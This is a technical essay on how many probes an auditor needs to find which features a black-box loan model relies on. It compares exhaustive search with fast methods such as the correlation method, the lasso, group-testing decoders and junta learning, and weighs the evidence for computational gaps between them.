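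The auditor must also know k to decide how many features to report. Removing this requirement takes fairly few extra probes. Without noise, the auditor of the loan model could send 330 Gaussian probes instead of 240 and report every feature with a tally above 74. By the same approximation as before, this finds exactly the right five features with about 95% probability.

The proof uses Gaussian probes for convenience. They would require answers such as "yes" to the degree 0.7, which a real form doesn't allow, but the table suggests that choosing each answer by coin toss works at least as well in the loan example. On/off masks, which remove text instead of reversing a statement, raise separate problems.

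The guarantee covers each support separately, with probes drawn at random. A regulator publishing one fixed list of probes for every model would need a stronger guarantee. According to Mazumdar and Sangwan, the best earlier bound for such a list grows like k^(3/2) when the weights are equal. For unequal weights, *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* gives a scheme that uses on the order of k² log(n/k) log n probes.

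Finally, the chance of an error must depend on the probe only through its score. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) shows that averaging can fail, even with Gaussian probes, if that chance stays below one half but otherwise varies freely from probe to probe. Suppose a judge sometimes marks a rejection letter as favourable when the application mentions a car. "Owns a car" then correlates with the recorded answers although the loan model ignores it. Averaging can therefore pick it out by mistake, and sending more probes makes that mistake more likely.

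### Fast methods with better constants or weaker assumptions

Some other fast methods relax one of these assumptions but usually add another. The 2025 scheme based on group testing allows unequal weights and doesn't use Gaussian probes. But even for one support at a time, it needs a factor of log k more probes than the correlation method, and all of them must be noiseless and specially designed.

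*One Scan 1-Bit Compressed Sensing* (Li, 2015) presents another method that goes through the features once, and it gives an explicit constant. The method finds the support with probability 1 − δ from 12.3 k ln(n/δ) noiseless answers, whatever the weights. For the loan model at δ = 5%, that is about 610 answers, more than the correlation method needs when the weights are equal. In Li's experiments, where the weights were unequal, his method needed orders of magnitude fewer probes than the correlation method. But it relies on probes with extremely uneven values, in which one feature often outweighs all the others combined, and yes/no statements cannot take such values.

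The most promising way to get a smaller constant is to use the tallies as a first guess and then improve on it. Takeuchi (2024) studies an algorithm of this type in *Generalized Approximate Message-Passing for Compressed Sensing with Sublinear Sparsity*. For one-bit answers, its first round amounts to computing the tallies. Each later round uses the current estimate of the weights to predict the scores, works out what the answers imply beyond that prediction, and correlates the remainder with the features again. This removes much of the variation that the other relevant features add to a tally. That variation is the main obstacle when there is little noise.

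Takeuchi derives equations that predict how many probes, as a multiple of k log(n/k), the algorithm needs to recover the weights exactly. In his simulations with one-bit answers, it needed fewer probes than the algorithms he compared it with. The theory again assumes Gaussian probes, and a follow-up, *Generalized Orthogonal Approximate Message-Passing for Sublinear Sparsity* (2025), notes that message-passing algorithms require k to grow without limit. The predictions are therefore a rough guide for a support of five features, and an auditor would have to run simulations to see how much of the gap between 240 and 56 probes such an algorithm can close.

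## The case that fast methods fall short when answers are graded

With one-bit answers and a small support, unlimited computing time reduces the number of probes the auditor needs by at most a constant factor. With graded answers, the reduction may be larger. *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients. Estimating Squared Error and the Phase Transition* (Gamarnik and Zadik, 2017) studies an auditor who sees the score plus noise, y = s + z, instead of only the score's sign. All k features in the support have weight 1, the auditor knows k, and every feature takes a random Gaussian value in every probe. When the noise is low, exhaustive search needs far fewer probes than any known fast method. The paper conjectures that the search problem is inherently hard when the number of probes is enough for exhaustive search but too small for the known fast methods. Later papers cite this as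 the conjecture that no fast method succeeds in that range.

### What exhaustive search can do

For each possible set of k features, exhaustive search predicts the answer to every probe by adding up the values of those features. It keeps the set with the smallest total squared error. The number of probes it needs is close to

m* = 2k log(n/k) / log(1 + k/σ²).

This is again the number of bits to learn, about k log(n/k), divided by the bits per answer. A graded answer carries at most ½ log(1 + k/σ²) bits, by Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. This maximum grows without limit as the noise falls, whereas a pass/fail answer never carries more than one bit.

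Suppose a much larger version of the loan model has n = 1,000,000 statements, of which k = 100 matter, and noise variance σ² = 1. An answer then carries at most 3.33 bits, and m* is about 400. The exact number of bits to learn is about 1,470, slightly more than k log(n/k), and using it raises the minimum to about 440. Mazumdar and Sangwan prove that m* is a lower limit for probes of any design, provided the mean of s² is at most k. They also show how many Gaussian probes are enough for exhaustive search to find exactly the right set, which is about 520 in this example. Exhaustive search is impractical, though, because it has to compare about 10^442 sets.

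Without noise, a single Gaussian probe would be enough, because no two sets of features have exactly the same sum, but the auditor would have to read the answer to more than 400 decimal places. Yes/no statements give much less information per probe. With 100 relevant statements of weight 1, a noiseless score is one of 101 whole numbers, and it carries about 4.4 bits if the auditor sets the statements by coin toss. The auditor then needs at least 336 probes, even without noise.

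### All or nothing

In *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019) proved that success begins abruptly at m* when n is very large, the support is somewhat smaller than √n and the ratio k/σ² is high. Exhaustive search finds nearly the whole support with slightly more than m* probes, but with slightly fewer, no method can find any fixed share of it, however small, or even tell reliably whether the answers depend on the features at all. Gamarnik and Zadik had shown this kind of failure only for exhaustive search, leaving open whether some other method could find part of the support.

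With m* probes, the auditor can identify the support only if every answer provides its full ½ log(1 + k/σ²) bits. An answer provides that much only if the auditor could not have predicted any of it from the earlier answers. But an auditor who already knew part of the support could predict part of the next answer. The earlier answers must therefore reveal almost nothing about the support until all of it becomes identifiable.

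For an auditor with a fixed budget, this means that 300 probes in the example would be wasted. The transition is less sharp at realistic sizes than in the limit. Reeves and colleagues' explicit guarantee for finite n requires about 920 probes in the example. With that many, exhaustive search identifies at least 90 of the 100 features with probability at least 86%.

### The lasso and its threshold

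The best-known fast method for graded answers is the lasso. It gives every feature i a weight wᵢ, uses the weighted sum to predict each answer yⱼ, and chooses the weights that minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − predicted yⱼ)² + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The second term adds λ for every unit of weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights are the method's estimate of the support. Because the weights may be fractions, every local minimum of the expression is also a global minimum, so a computer can find the minimum by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the expression's value.

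Gamarnik and Zadik quote a theorem by Martin Wainwright that gives the number of Gaussian probes the lasso needs when the noise is small compared with k:

(2k + σ²) ln n.

As n grows, the lasso is nearly certain to find the exact support with 1% more probes than the threshold, and nearly certain to fail with 1% fewer. In the example, the threshold is about 2,800 probes, seven times m*.

The main term, 2k ln n, arises because an idle feature's values over m probes can resemble the combined pattern of the relevant features by chance. The typical strength of this resemblance is √(k/m), and the strongest resemblance among n idle features is about √(2k ln n / m). When m falls below 2k ln n, this value exceeds 1 and the lasso gives weight to an idle feature.

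The correlation method needs roughly 6,900 graded answers in the example, by the same approximation as for one-bit answers. The lasso therefore needs fewer answers by a constant factor, but the number needed grows at the same order for both methods while the noise is low.

### The geometric evidence for a barrier

To see why a fast method might get stuck, Gamarnik and Zadik looked at how well wrong sets of features fit the answers. Let ζ be the share of the support that a candidate set gets wrong. They approximate the typical error per answer of the best-fitting set of this kind by the curve

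Γ(ζ) = √(2ζk + σ²) × e^(−ζ k ln n / m).

The first factor rises with ζ because wrong features make worse predictions. The second falls because there are many more sets with many wrong features, and the best of so many fits rather well by luck.

With 1,000 probes in the example, the right set of 100 features has an error of 1.0, the best set with 36 wrong features has an error of 5.2, and the best entirely wrong set has an error of 3.6. A search that swaps one feature at a time and accepts only improvements begins among sets that are almost entirely wrong. Near the best of these, swapping in a correct feature tends to increase the error. To reach the right set, the search would have to let the error rise from 3.6 to 5.2 before it could fall to 1.0.

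With 3,000 probes the hill is gone, and the curve rises all the way from 1.0 for the right set to 8.9 for an entirely wrong one, so replacing wrong features with right ones keeps improving the fit. The hill disappears at exactly (2k + σ²) ln n probes, which is the lasso's threshold. Two quite different calculations give the same number, which is a good reason to take the conjecture seriously. With only 300 probes, the best entirely wrong set has an error of 0.14 and fits better than the right set.

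The curve is only a lower bound on the error, up to a constant factor. Gamarnik and Zadik prove an *overlap gap*, meaning that every set that fits the answers well enough shares either a lot with the true support or only a little, never an amount in between. Their theorem requires noise that grows with n, and it covers only probe counts up to a small, unspecified constant times k ln n. From there up to 2k ln n, the argument for a barrier relies on the curve.

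An overlap gap also rules out only methods that minimise one particular measure of error in small steps, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. Their example is the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Overlap gaps exist there even for cliques that fast methods can find, and a modified measure of error is easy to minimise. The lasso also minimises something other than the error of whole sets, so an overlap gap among sets does not by itself explain why it fails.

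### The evidence from low-degree polynomials

Another approach tries to cover nearly all fast methods at once by treating each method as a polynomial in the data and working out what degree it needs to solve the problem. The tallies of the correlation method, for example, have degree 2 because each term multiplies a feature's value by an answer. The *low-degree conjecture* holds that, for natural problems with some noise, if all polynomials of degree around log n fail, then every fast method fails. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys the many problems in which such polynomials do as well as the best known algorithms, but warns against overconfidence in hardness conjectures based on them.

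For graded answers, *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Mixed Sparse Linear Regression* (2023) derives a bound of this kind that holds at every noise level. If the low-degree conjecture is true, fast methods need order (k + σ²) log n probes just to detect that the answers depend on the features. The lasso and the correlation method succeed with the same order of probes, so the evidence fits the conjecture well in order of growth.

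The bound's constant is small, however. For a support of size k = n^θ, with θ below one half, the bound is (1 − 2θ)(k + σ²) ln n. In the example, θ is one third and the bound is about 465 probes, barely more than exhaustive search needs. That leaves nearly the whole range up to 2,800 uncovered. Detecting a dependence can be easier than finding the support, so the true barrier for finding it may be higher, but this theorem doesn't show that.

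The geometric and low-degree evidence also overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent approaches would be. *The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (2022) connects low-degree bounds to a geometric criterion from statistical physics and uses the connection to derive bounds for detection in sparse regression. For a related family of problems, in which one observes a signal plus Gaussian noise, it proves that when low-degree polynomials fail by a sufficient margin, random searches that move in small steps take exponentially long.

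Recent work has found exceptions to the low-degree conjecture. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) construct a problem in which the task is to detect that a small share of the data points lie exactly at zero. Looking for points at or near zero solves it quickly, even with noise, but polynomials fail even when their degree is as high as a power of the dimension. The paper also describes a 2025 counterexample by Buhai and colleagues, built from error-correcting codes, whose algorithm takes somewhat longer than polynomial time. Older exceptions use exact algebra and fail under a little noise.

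None of these exceptions involves finding features from weighted sums. They weaken the general argument that a problem is hard if low-degree methods fail on it, but they don't give the auditor a fast method. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, acknowledges the counterexamples and still regards the framework as highly valuable for prediction. That seems fair, though for the million-statement example the constants matter more than the framework's general standing.

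A full proof of the Gamarnik–Zadik conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ, and so settle the most famous open question in computer science. If P were equal to NP, a fast method could carry out the minimisation behind exhaustive search and would succeed wherever exhaustive search does. A single fast algorithm would disprove the conjecture. In their May 2026 survey, Maleki and colleagues still define the hard range of such problems as the range where no fast method is known, and they cite the overlap gap in sparse regression as evidence of a barrier.

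### Ways round the barrier

The conjecture concerns random Gaussian probes, so it may not apply to an auditor who can design the probes. Mazumdar and Sangwan give an example for noiseless answers in which the probe assigns the features the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. (They divide everything by 2^n to keep the probe within the strength limit.) The answer is the sum of the relevant features' values, and its binary digits show which features these are. If the answer is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the relevant features are 1, 3 and 4. This method needs only one probe and about n steps of computing.

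This probe is of little use in an audit because yes/no statements cannot take values that double a thousand times, and even tiny noise wipes out most of the digits after the division by 2^n. But the probe does show that the barrier, if it exists, depends on the probes as well as the number of features. Mazumdar and Sangwan leave open whether any design and fast method together can use fewer than order (k + σ²) log n probes when the answers are noisy.

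Engineers have come closer to m* under noise by controlling the support instead of the probes. Reeves and colleagues describe codes for noisy channels in which the features are divided into k blocks, exactly one feature in each block is relevant, and the designer chooses the sizes of the weights. Several fast decoders then succeed with only slightly more than m* probes. An auditor can't choose how a loan model weights its features. For an arbitrary support with equal weights, Reeves and colleagues say that designing a fast method that needs close to m* probes is largely an open problem.

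Exhaustive search can also take less time in practice than the number of sets suggests. *Sparse Classification* reports earlier work by two of its authors that used integer optimisation, which discards large groups of candidate sets without checking each one. This method solved regression problems with features and observations in the hundreds of thousands exactly, and recovered the full support from less data than the lasso needed. Below a certain number of observations the algorithm was slow and returned the wrong support, but above that number it was fast and accurate. One would expect this if a hard range exists but starts somewhat below the lasso's threshold. An auditor with graded answers could reasonably try such a solver before running more probes.

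### Why the gap in order closes with one-bit answers

Mazumdar and Sangwan find no such gap in order for one-bit answers. The gap closes because the information limit rises to the same order as the number of probes the fast method needs, while the fast method gets no better. Pass/fail answers can never make the search easier than graded ones, because anyone with graded answers can throw away everything except the sign.

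The table shows this for n = 1,000,000 and k = 100 as the noise falls. The graded columns use the formulas for m* and the lasso. The one-bit minimum is 1,470 bits divided by the information in one answer to a Gaussian probe. The last column uses the earlier approximation for the correlation method.

| Noise variance σ² | Graded, exhaustive search | Graded, lasso | One-bit, minimum for any method | One-bit, correlation method |
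|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2,800 | 1,640 | 10,900 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2,800 | 1,480 | 10,800 |
| 0.0001 | 130 | 2,800 | 1,470 | 10,800 |

With graded answers, less noise reduces the number of probes exhaustive search needs but hardly helps the lasso, whose main difficulty is the chance resemblance between features. As noise falls, the ratio of the lasso's probe count to that of exhaustive search grows from 7 to 14 to 21, and it has no upper limit. With one-bit answers, the minimum number of probes cannot fall below 1,470 however little noise there is, and the ratio stays near 7.

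The two gaps are about equally wide at σ² = 1. An auditor with 2,000 pass/fail answers may have enough information to identify all 100 features but no fast way to do so.

Heavy noise has a similar effect on graded answers. Once σ² is as large as k, m* is of order σ² log(n/k), and the correlation method needs the same order of probes as long as the support is small. The Gamarnik–Zadik gap therefore arises when a model's numerical answers are nearly exact, and hardly arises for an auditor who relies on an erratic judge.

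### The price of a one-bit answer

How many more probes an auditor needs when answers are pass/fail instead of graded depends mostly on the noise. In the example with σ² = 1, the minimum number of probes is about four times as high for one-bit answers as for graded ones. The fast methods in the table also differ by a factor of about four, but much of that difference comes from the lasso's better constant. If the auditor uses the correlation method in both cases, one-bit answers require π/2, or about 1.57, times as many probes.

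The same factor appears in the information limit when the noise is heavy. For a fixed k and Gaussian probes, Scarlett and Cevher found that keeping only the sign multiplies the limit by exactly π/2, from 2σ² ln n to πσ² ln n when the weights are 1. For the original loan model with a thousand statements and σ² = 50, the limit rises from about 690 probes to 1,085.

The gap between one-bit and graded answers is much wider when a fixed share of all features matters and the noise is low. Scarlett and Cevher's minimum is of order n√(log n) one-bit answers, compared with order n graded ones. The ratio grows without limit, but slowly, since √(log n) is only about 4.5 for a million features.

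These factors limit how much graded access is worth. If a provider charges extra for the probability of "approve" and the noise is heavy, an auditor looking for a few features should pay at most about 57% more per probe than for a plain decision. When the model has little noise, the probabilities can be worth several times as much, if the auditor has a method that uses them.

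## The case that fast methods fall short when every feature is needed

Many lending rules are lists of minimum requirements. Suppose the loan model approves an application only if all five statements in the support are present. This is still a rule about a sum of features, but the threshold is now five instead of three. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each of the thousand statements, the Gaussian approximation used earlier implies that the correlation method needs nearly 8,000 probes, compared with 220 when any three of the five statements were enough.

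Better masks and better decoders eliminate most of the extra probes fast methods need, leaving only a constant factor. For large n and a small support, the best known fast method for random masks needs about 1.44 times as many probes as exhaustive search. Researchers have disagreed about whether a better fast method could close that gap.

### The same problem as mixed blood samples

The auditor starts from an application that contains all five statements and therefore passes. Each probe masks some of the thousand statements and fails if any of the five is masked. Finding the five is therefore the same problem as Dorfman's blood-testing problem.

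| Audit | Blood testing |
|---|---|
| Feature | Person |
| Feature in the support | Infected person |
| Features that a mask removes | People whose blood goes into one mixed sample |
| Fail | Positive test |
| Pass | Negative test |

Results about group testing therefore apply directly to the audit, as long as the answers are free of noise. They also apply to the reverse case, where a behaviour appears when any one of k features is present, such as a refusal that any of five words can trigger. The auditor then starts from an input without these words and adds features instead of removing them. *Learning to Understand* (2024) also uses mask designs and probe counts from group testing, but to find interactions between a model's input features.

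Removing one statement at a time is reliable under this rule, because losing any one of the five turns a pass into a fail. But it takes a thousand probes, and the counting bound allows as few as 43.

### How many features to remove

Coin-toss masks work poorly here because they remove too much. With half of the statements gone, all five relevant ones remain in only 1 probe out of 32. Because nearly every probe fails, each result provides only 0.2 bits on average, and the minimum rises from 43 probes to 214. The minimum grows quickly with the number of relevant statements. With ten, only 1 probe in 1,024 passes and the minimum is about 7,000, far more than testing the statements one at a time would take.

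The remedy is to choose the share of removed features so that half of the probes pass. If a mask keeps each feature with probability r, independently of the others, all k relevant ones survive with probability r^k. Setting this to one half gives

r = 2^(−1/k).

For k = 5, r is 0.871, so a mask removes about 129 of the thousand statements on average, and each answer gives a full bit of information. For larger supports, the share to remove is close to 0.69/k.

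This calculation requires k, which the auditor may not know, but a rough guess is enough. Aldridge and colleagues give a formula for how many more probes a wrong guess requires with COMP, the simpler of the two decoders described below. By that formula, masks designed for twice the true number of relevant features require about 21% more probes than the best masks, and masks designed for half the true number require about 36% more. The auditor can also detect a wrong guess from the probe results. If far more than half of a first batch fails, the masks are removing too many features.

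### Two fast decoders

A passing probe rules out every feature that its mask removed, because the probe would have failed if any of them were in the support. The simplest decoder, combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit (COMP), uses only this fact. It rules out all the features it can and reports the rest.

A second decoder, DD (for "definite defectives"), also uses the failing probes. Each failing probe must have removed at least one relevant feature. If passing probes have cleared all but one of the features it removed, the remaining one must be relevant. DD reports only the features it can prove relevant in this way.

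Take a small form with five statements, of which the model requires "salaried job" and "no missed payments".

| Probe | Statements removed | Answer | Not cleared by a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owns a car, phone contract | Pass | – |
| 2 | Salaried job, owns a car | Fail | Salaried job |
| 3 | No missed payments, savings account | Fail | No missed payments, savings account |
| 4 | No missed payments, phone contract | Fail | No missed payments |

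Probe 1 rules out the car and the phone contract. COMP reports the other three statements, which is one too many. Only the salaried job can explain probe 2, and only the payment record can explain probe 4, so DD reports these two. It leaves out the savings account, which no probe has proved relevant or irrelevant.

Without noise, the COMP decoder lists every relevant feature but may include idle ones, while the DD decoder lists only relevant features but may miss some. An auditor can run both on the same answers without running more probes. If the two lists match, they contain exactly the relevant features.

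### How many probes the decoders need

For COMP the count follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a mask removes a given feature. A probe clears a given idle feature if its mask removes that feature and keeps all k relevant ones, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^k. This is highest when p = 1/(k + 1), where it is roughly 1/(ek), with e ≈ 2.72. After m probes, the chance that an idle feature is still uncleared is therefore about e^(−m/(ek)). With nearly n idle features, the expected number left falls below one when m exceeds

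ek ln n.

DD can tolerate a few uncleared idle features, as long as they are rare compared with the relevant ones. Making them that rare takes only ek ln(n/k) probes. Every relevant feature must also be the only possible explanation for a fail at least once, which takes ek ln k probes. The same probes serve both purposes, so DD needs the larger of the two numbers.

These formulas give the number of probes at which success becomes nearly certain as n grows, but they aren't accurate for a form with only a thousand statements. The last column of the next table directly estimates the number of probes needed for 95% success when masks remove each statement with probability 13%. These estimates are not published results.

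| Method | Formula for large n | Its value for the loan model | Probes for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP | ek ln n | 94 | 150 |
| DD | ek × the larger of ln(n/k) and ln k | 72 | 90 |
| Exhaustive search | k log(n/k) | 38 | 80 |

Exhaustive search needs far more than 38 probes because 4,975 wrong sets differ from the support in only one feature, and each probe has only a 13% chance of telling such a set from the support. An auditor who chooses each probe after seeing the previous answers can get closer to 43 probes.

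DD needs only about an eighth more probes than exhaustive search at this size, so the loan model's auditor loses very little by using a fast method. The difference is larger for the form with a million statements and 100 relevant ones, where DD's formula gives about 2,500 probes and the counting bound is 1,470.

Part of that difference arises because masks that remove each feature independently remove some features much less often than others, so the probes provide little information about them. The auditor can instead remove every feature in nearly the same number of randomly chosen probes, about 0.69m/k of them. For the loan model with 100 probes, each statement would be missing from about 14. Aldridge and colleagues report that these more even masks reduce the probe counts given by both decoders' formulas by 23%, to 72 for COMP and 55 for DD in the loan example, and to about 1,920 for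 DD in the larger one.

With even masks and a small support, DD's formula requires 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as many probes as the threshold for exhaustive search. Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019) proved in *Information-Theoretic and Algorithmic Thresholds for Group Testing* that exhaustive search finds the exact support with slightly more than the larger of k log(n/k) and (k log k)/ln 2 probes, and that DD fails with slightly fewer than its formula requires. For supports larger than about √n, the two thresholds are equal, so DD needs about as many probes as exhaustive search.

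The same paper also covers SCOMP, a more elaborate decoder that starts from DD's list and keeps adding the feature that explains the most unexplained fails until none remain. SCOMP had beaten DD in experiments, and its inventors conjectured that it would also need fewer probes in theory. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved that as n grows, SCOMP has the same failure threshold as DD. SCOMP may still do better at realistic sizes, since an advantage there can vanish in the limit. In a simulation that Aldridge and colleagues present, with 500 items of which 10 were relevant, SCOMP came close to exhaustive search and COMP was well behind.

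### The evidence against a gap for random masks

The dispute is mostly about masks that remove each feature independently, with half of the probes passing, and about finding nearly all of the support instead of all of it. For this relaxed goal, the limit is k log(n/k) probes. The best known fast method is separate decoding, which is related to the correlation method and evaluates each feature on its own. It reports the features that no passing mask removed and that enough failing masks did. It needs 1.44 times the limit, and the question is whether any fast method can succeed with fewer probes.

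Iliopoulos and Zadik (2021), in *Group testing and local search*, argued that a very simple fast method can probably find nearly all of the support. The method starts with any k features that no passing probe has cleared. It then repeatedly tries swapping one of them for another uncleared feature, and usually keeps the swap if the new set explains more of the fails. A set explains a fail if that probe's mask removed at least one feature in the set. With k log(n/k) or more probes, any set of k uncleared features that explains nearly all the fails must contain nearly all of the support, so the search only has to find such a set.

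Iliopoulos and Zadik checked whether this search would meet the kind of barrier that Gamarnik and Zadik had found for graded answers. For each possible number of correct features in a set, they estimated the fewest fails that such a set could leave unexplained. This estimate never rises as the number of correct features grows, however close the number of probes is to the limit, so if it is right, no barrier would trap the search.

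They supported this with simulations of about a thousand items, in which the search quickly found sets that explained every fail. They did not prove that their estimate was accurate. It came from a first-moment calculation, which uses the average number of well-fitting sets over all random draws of the masks in place of the number in a typical experiment.

### The evidence for a gap

*Statistical and Computational Phase Transitions in Group Testing* (Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues, 2022), which Zadik coauthored, reached the opposite conclusion. As in the work on graded answers, the evidence comes from low-degree polynomials and concerns the easier task of detecting whether the answers depend on the features at all. The paper gives the exact number of probes at which low-degree polynomials start to succeed. For small supports, this number is above the limit for exhaustive search, with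 both independent and even masks.

The paper proves that finding nearly all of the support is at least as hard as detection, so the evidence also applies to that task. But the local search isn't a low-degree polynomial, and Coja-Oghlan and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their result did not rule it out. A working search would have been an important counterexample to the idea that low-degree polynomials are as powerful as any fast method.

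How much of the range this evidence covers depends on the size of the support. For even masks and a support of size k = n^α, Aldridge and colleagues give the point below which low-degree polynomials fail as

(1/ln 2) × (1 − α / (2(1 − α))) × k log(n/k).

When α is close to zero, this expression is 1.44 times the limit, so the evidence covers the whole gap. At α = 0.23, or 5 features among 1,000, it is 1.22 times the limit, so the evidence doesn't rule out a fast method that needs between 1.22 and 1.44 times the limit. Above about α = 0.38, the expression falls below the limit and no longer indicates any gap.

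### Why the averages misled

Lovig and Zadik (2024) proved in *On The MCMC Performance In Bernoulli Group Testing* that the barrier to local search does exist for sufficiently small supports, and that the first-moment estimate had missed it.

The estimate failed because an average can be very different from a typical value. Suppose one in a thousand draws of the masks produces a million well-fitting sets and the others produce none. The average is a thousand sets per draw, but an auditor who draws masks once will almost certainly find none. In group testing, the misleading draws are those that remove some relevant features unusually often. When Lovig and Zadik repeated the calculation without these draws, the barrier appeared, and they proved that the corrected estimate is accurate.

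As a result, the search takes longer than any polynomial in n whenever the number of probes is below about 1.47 times the limit. This holds for all searches that swap one feature at a time and strongly favour better fits, provided that α is below a small constant, which the theorem doesn't specify. Separate decoding needs only about 1.44 times the limit, so for large n local search does worse than separate decoding and can't close the gap.

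Both the low-degree and the local-search evidence now suggest that random masks with small supports have a computational gap. Neither proves this, and in their May 2026 survey, Aldridge and colleagues still consider it conceivable that another kind of method could do better. The evidence is weaker for larger supports because the theorem on local search applies only to small α and the low-degree bound weakens as α grows.

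The theorem doesn't contradict the early simulations, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit, while the simulations used about a thousand items, the same size as the loan example. Aldridge and colleagues point out that at practical problem sizes the local search matched exhaustive search and may still significantly outperform COMP, DD and separate decoding. Local search is a sensible method to try for an auditor who has a thousand features and can run only 80 probes.

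### Masks with a structure

The gap depends on how the auditor draws the masks. The four researchers who wrote the 2019 paper later designed masks that let a fast decoder find the exact support with the same threshold number of probes as exhaustive search, for every α between 0 and 1. They also proved that no list of probes fixed in advance can succeed with fewer.

The method, called *spatial coupling*, comes from coding theory. It divides the features into equal compartments arranged in a circle, and divides the probes in the same way. Each feature is missing only from probes in its own compartment and the next few. The features in the first few compartments also get enough extra probes for DD to identify the relevant ones.

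From this starting point, which purely random masks would not provide, the decoder works its way round the circle. At each new compartment, it can set aside the fails explained by relevant features it has already identified in earlier compartments. For each uncleared feature in the new compartment, it then counts the remaining fails in which that feature was missing. Relevant features have higher counts on average. The decoder gives more weight to fails from nearby probe compartments, because it has already identified more of the relevant features that could have caused them.

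This leaves a small number of mistakes, which a final stage corrects. For each feature on its list, the decoder counts the fails that no other feature on the list explains. This count is high for relevant features and low for wrongly listed ones. Each round reduces the number of mistakes by at least a factor of three.

For exact identification with a list of probes fixed in advance, the threshold is the larger of k log(n/k) and (k log k)/ln 2. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the k relevant features among n. The second accounts for the risk that every mask that removes a relevant feature also removes another relevant one. Those probes would fail whether or not the first feature was relevant, so they can't reveal it. The second term is larger only when k exceeds about n^0.41, so when fewer features are relevant, the structured design removes the whole factor of 1.44.

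For an auditor, this advantage is still theoretical. Aldridge and colleagues know of no attempt to test the design experimentally, and list its practical performance as an open problem. The proof uses √(ln n) compartments and spreads each feature's removals over ln ln n of them. These numbers are 2.6 and 1.9 for a thousand statements, and 3.7 and 2.6 for a million, so the circle has too few compartments for the decoder to accumulate much information as it goes round. Aldridge and colleagues suggest tuning both numbers. Until someone does, even random masks with DD or a local search are the more practical choice.

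## The case that features must be sought in combinations

Suppose the loan model approves an application when an even number of the five statements in the support are "no" and rejects it otherwise. Such a rule is called a *parity*. If the auditor sets every statement by coin toss, each of the five is "yes" in about half of the approvals and half of the rejections, like the 995 idle statements, so its expected correlation with the answer is zero. The correlation method therefore does no better than picking five statements at random, however many probes the auditor sends. Tallies for pairs, triples or groups of four don't help either, because any of the five left out of the group can still reverse the answer.

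Yet the answers contain all the information the auditor needs. The parity of a wrong set of five statements gives the right answer in exactly half of all applications. There are 8 trillion wrong sets, and each probe eliminates about half of those that remain. After 48 noiseless probes, the chance that any wrong set survives is at most about 3%, so exhaustive search needs few probes beyond the minimum of 43.

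A fast method exists for noiseless parities, but it needs many more probes. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* notes that a parity can be found by solving linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each probe gives one equation, and the loan model has a thousand unknowns, so the auditor needs slightly more than a thousand probes. Testing one statement at a time would work just as well, since changing any of the five always reverses the answer.

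Solving the equations doesn't work when the answers are noisy. If a judge gets one answer in ten wrong, the chance that a thousand equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a few wrong ones are enough to spoil the solution. Finding a sparse parity quickly from noisy coin-toss probes is a long-standing open problem when k grows with n. Even counting the relevant features may be hard, because *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2024) shows that a fast way to estimate that number to within a given factor would also give a fast way to find the features.

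### Arbitrary rules on k features

A *k-junta* is a rule that depends on only k of the n features, in any way. The three-out-of-five rule, the list of five requirements and the parity are all 5-juntas. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), Avrim Blum and Pat Langley posed the problem of learning juntas from random examples in 1994, and it has become one of the most studied problems in learning theory.

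Finding a junta takes few probes but can take a lot of computing time. In *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008), the number of random examples grows with log n and 2^k, while the computing time grows as n raised to a multiple of k. Trying every set of k features takes about n^k steps. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio lowered this to about n^(0.7k), and Gregory Valiant to about n^(0.6k). *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (2019) gives Valiant's exponent as ωk/4, where ω is below 2.373 and multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps. For the loan model, n^(0.6k) is about a billion steps, which a computer can manage, but with ten relevant statements it is about 10¹⁸.

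*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a survey from November 2025, still listed Valiant's algorithm as the fastest for coin-toss probes. It also explains why the problem matters for decision trees, a more familiar kind of rule. A tree of modest size can compute any junta on log n features (about ten for a thousand statements), so a fast method for learning such trees would also have to solve juntas of that size.

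The hard part is finding the first relevant feature. Once the auditor knows one, they can split the probes by whether that feature is "yes" or "no", and within each group the rule depends on at most k − 1 features. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* uses this to prove that a method for finding one relevant feature can be extended to find them all. A parity is the worst case because no single feature, and no combination smaller than the full set of relevant features, helps the auditor find the first one.

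Many lending rules don't have this problem because they are *monotone*, meaning that changing a statement from "no" to "yes" can never turn a pass into a fail. In a monotone rule, every relevant feature has a positive correlation with the answer. Each one decides the answer in at least one of the 2^(k−1) settings of the others, so with coin-toss probes its correlation is at least 1/2^(k−1), or 1/16 for five features. The list of five requirements has exactly this correlation, and it needed nearly 8,000 coin-toss probes. By the same approximation, no monotone rule on five features needs many more. The correlation method therefore works for all monotone juntas, although the number of probes can grow exponentially with k.

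### Staying close to one application

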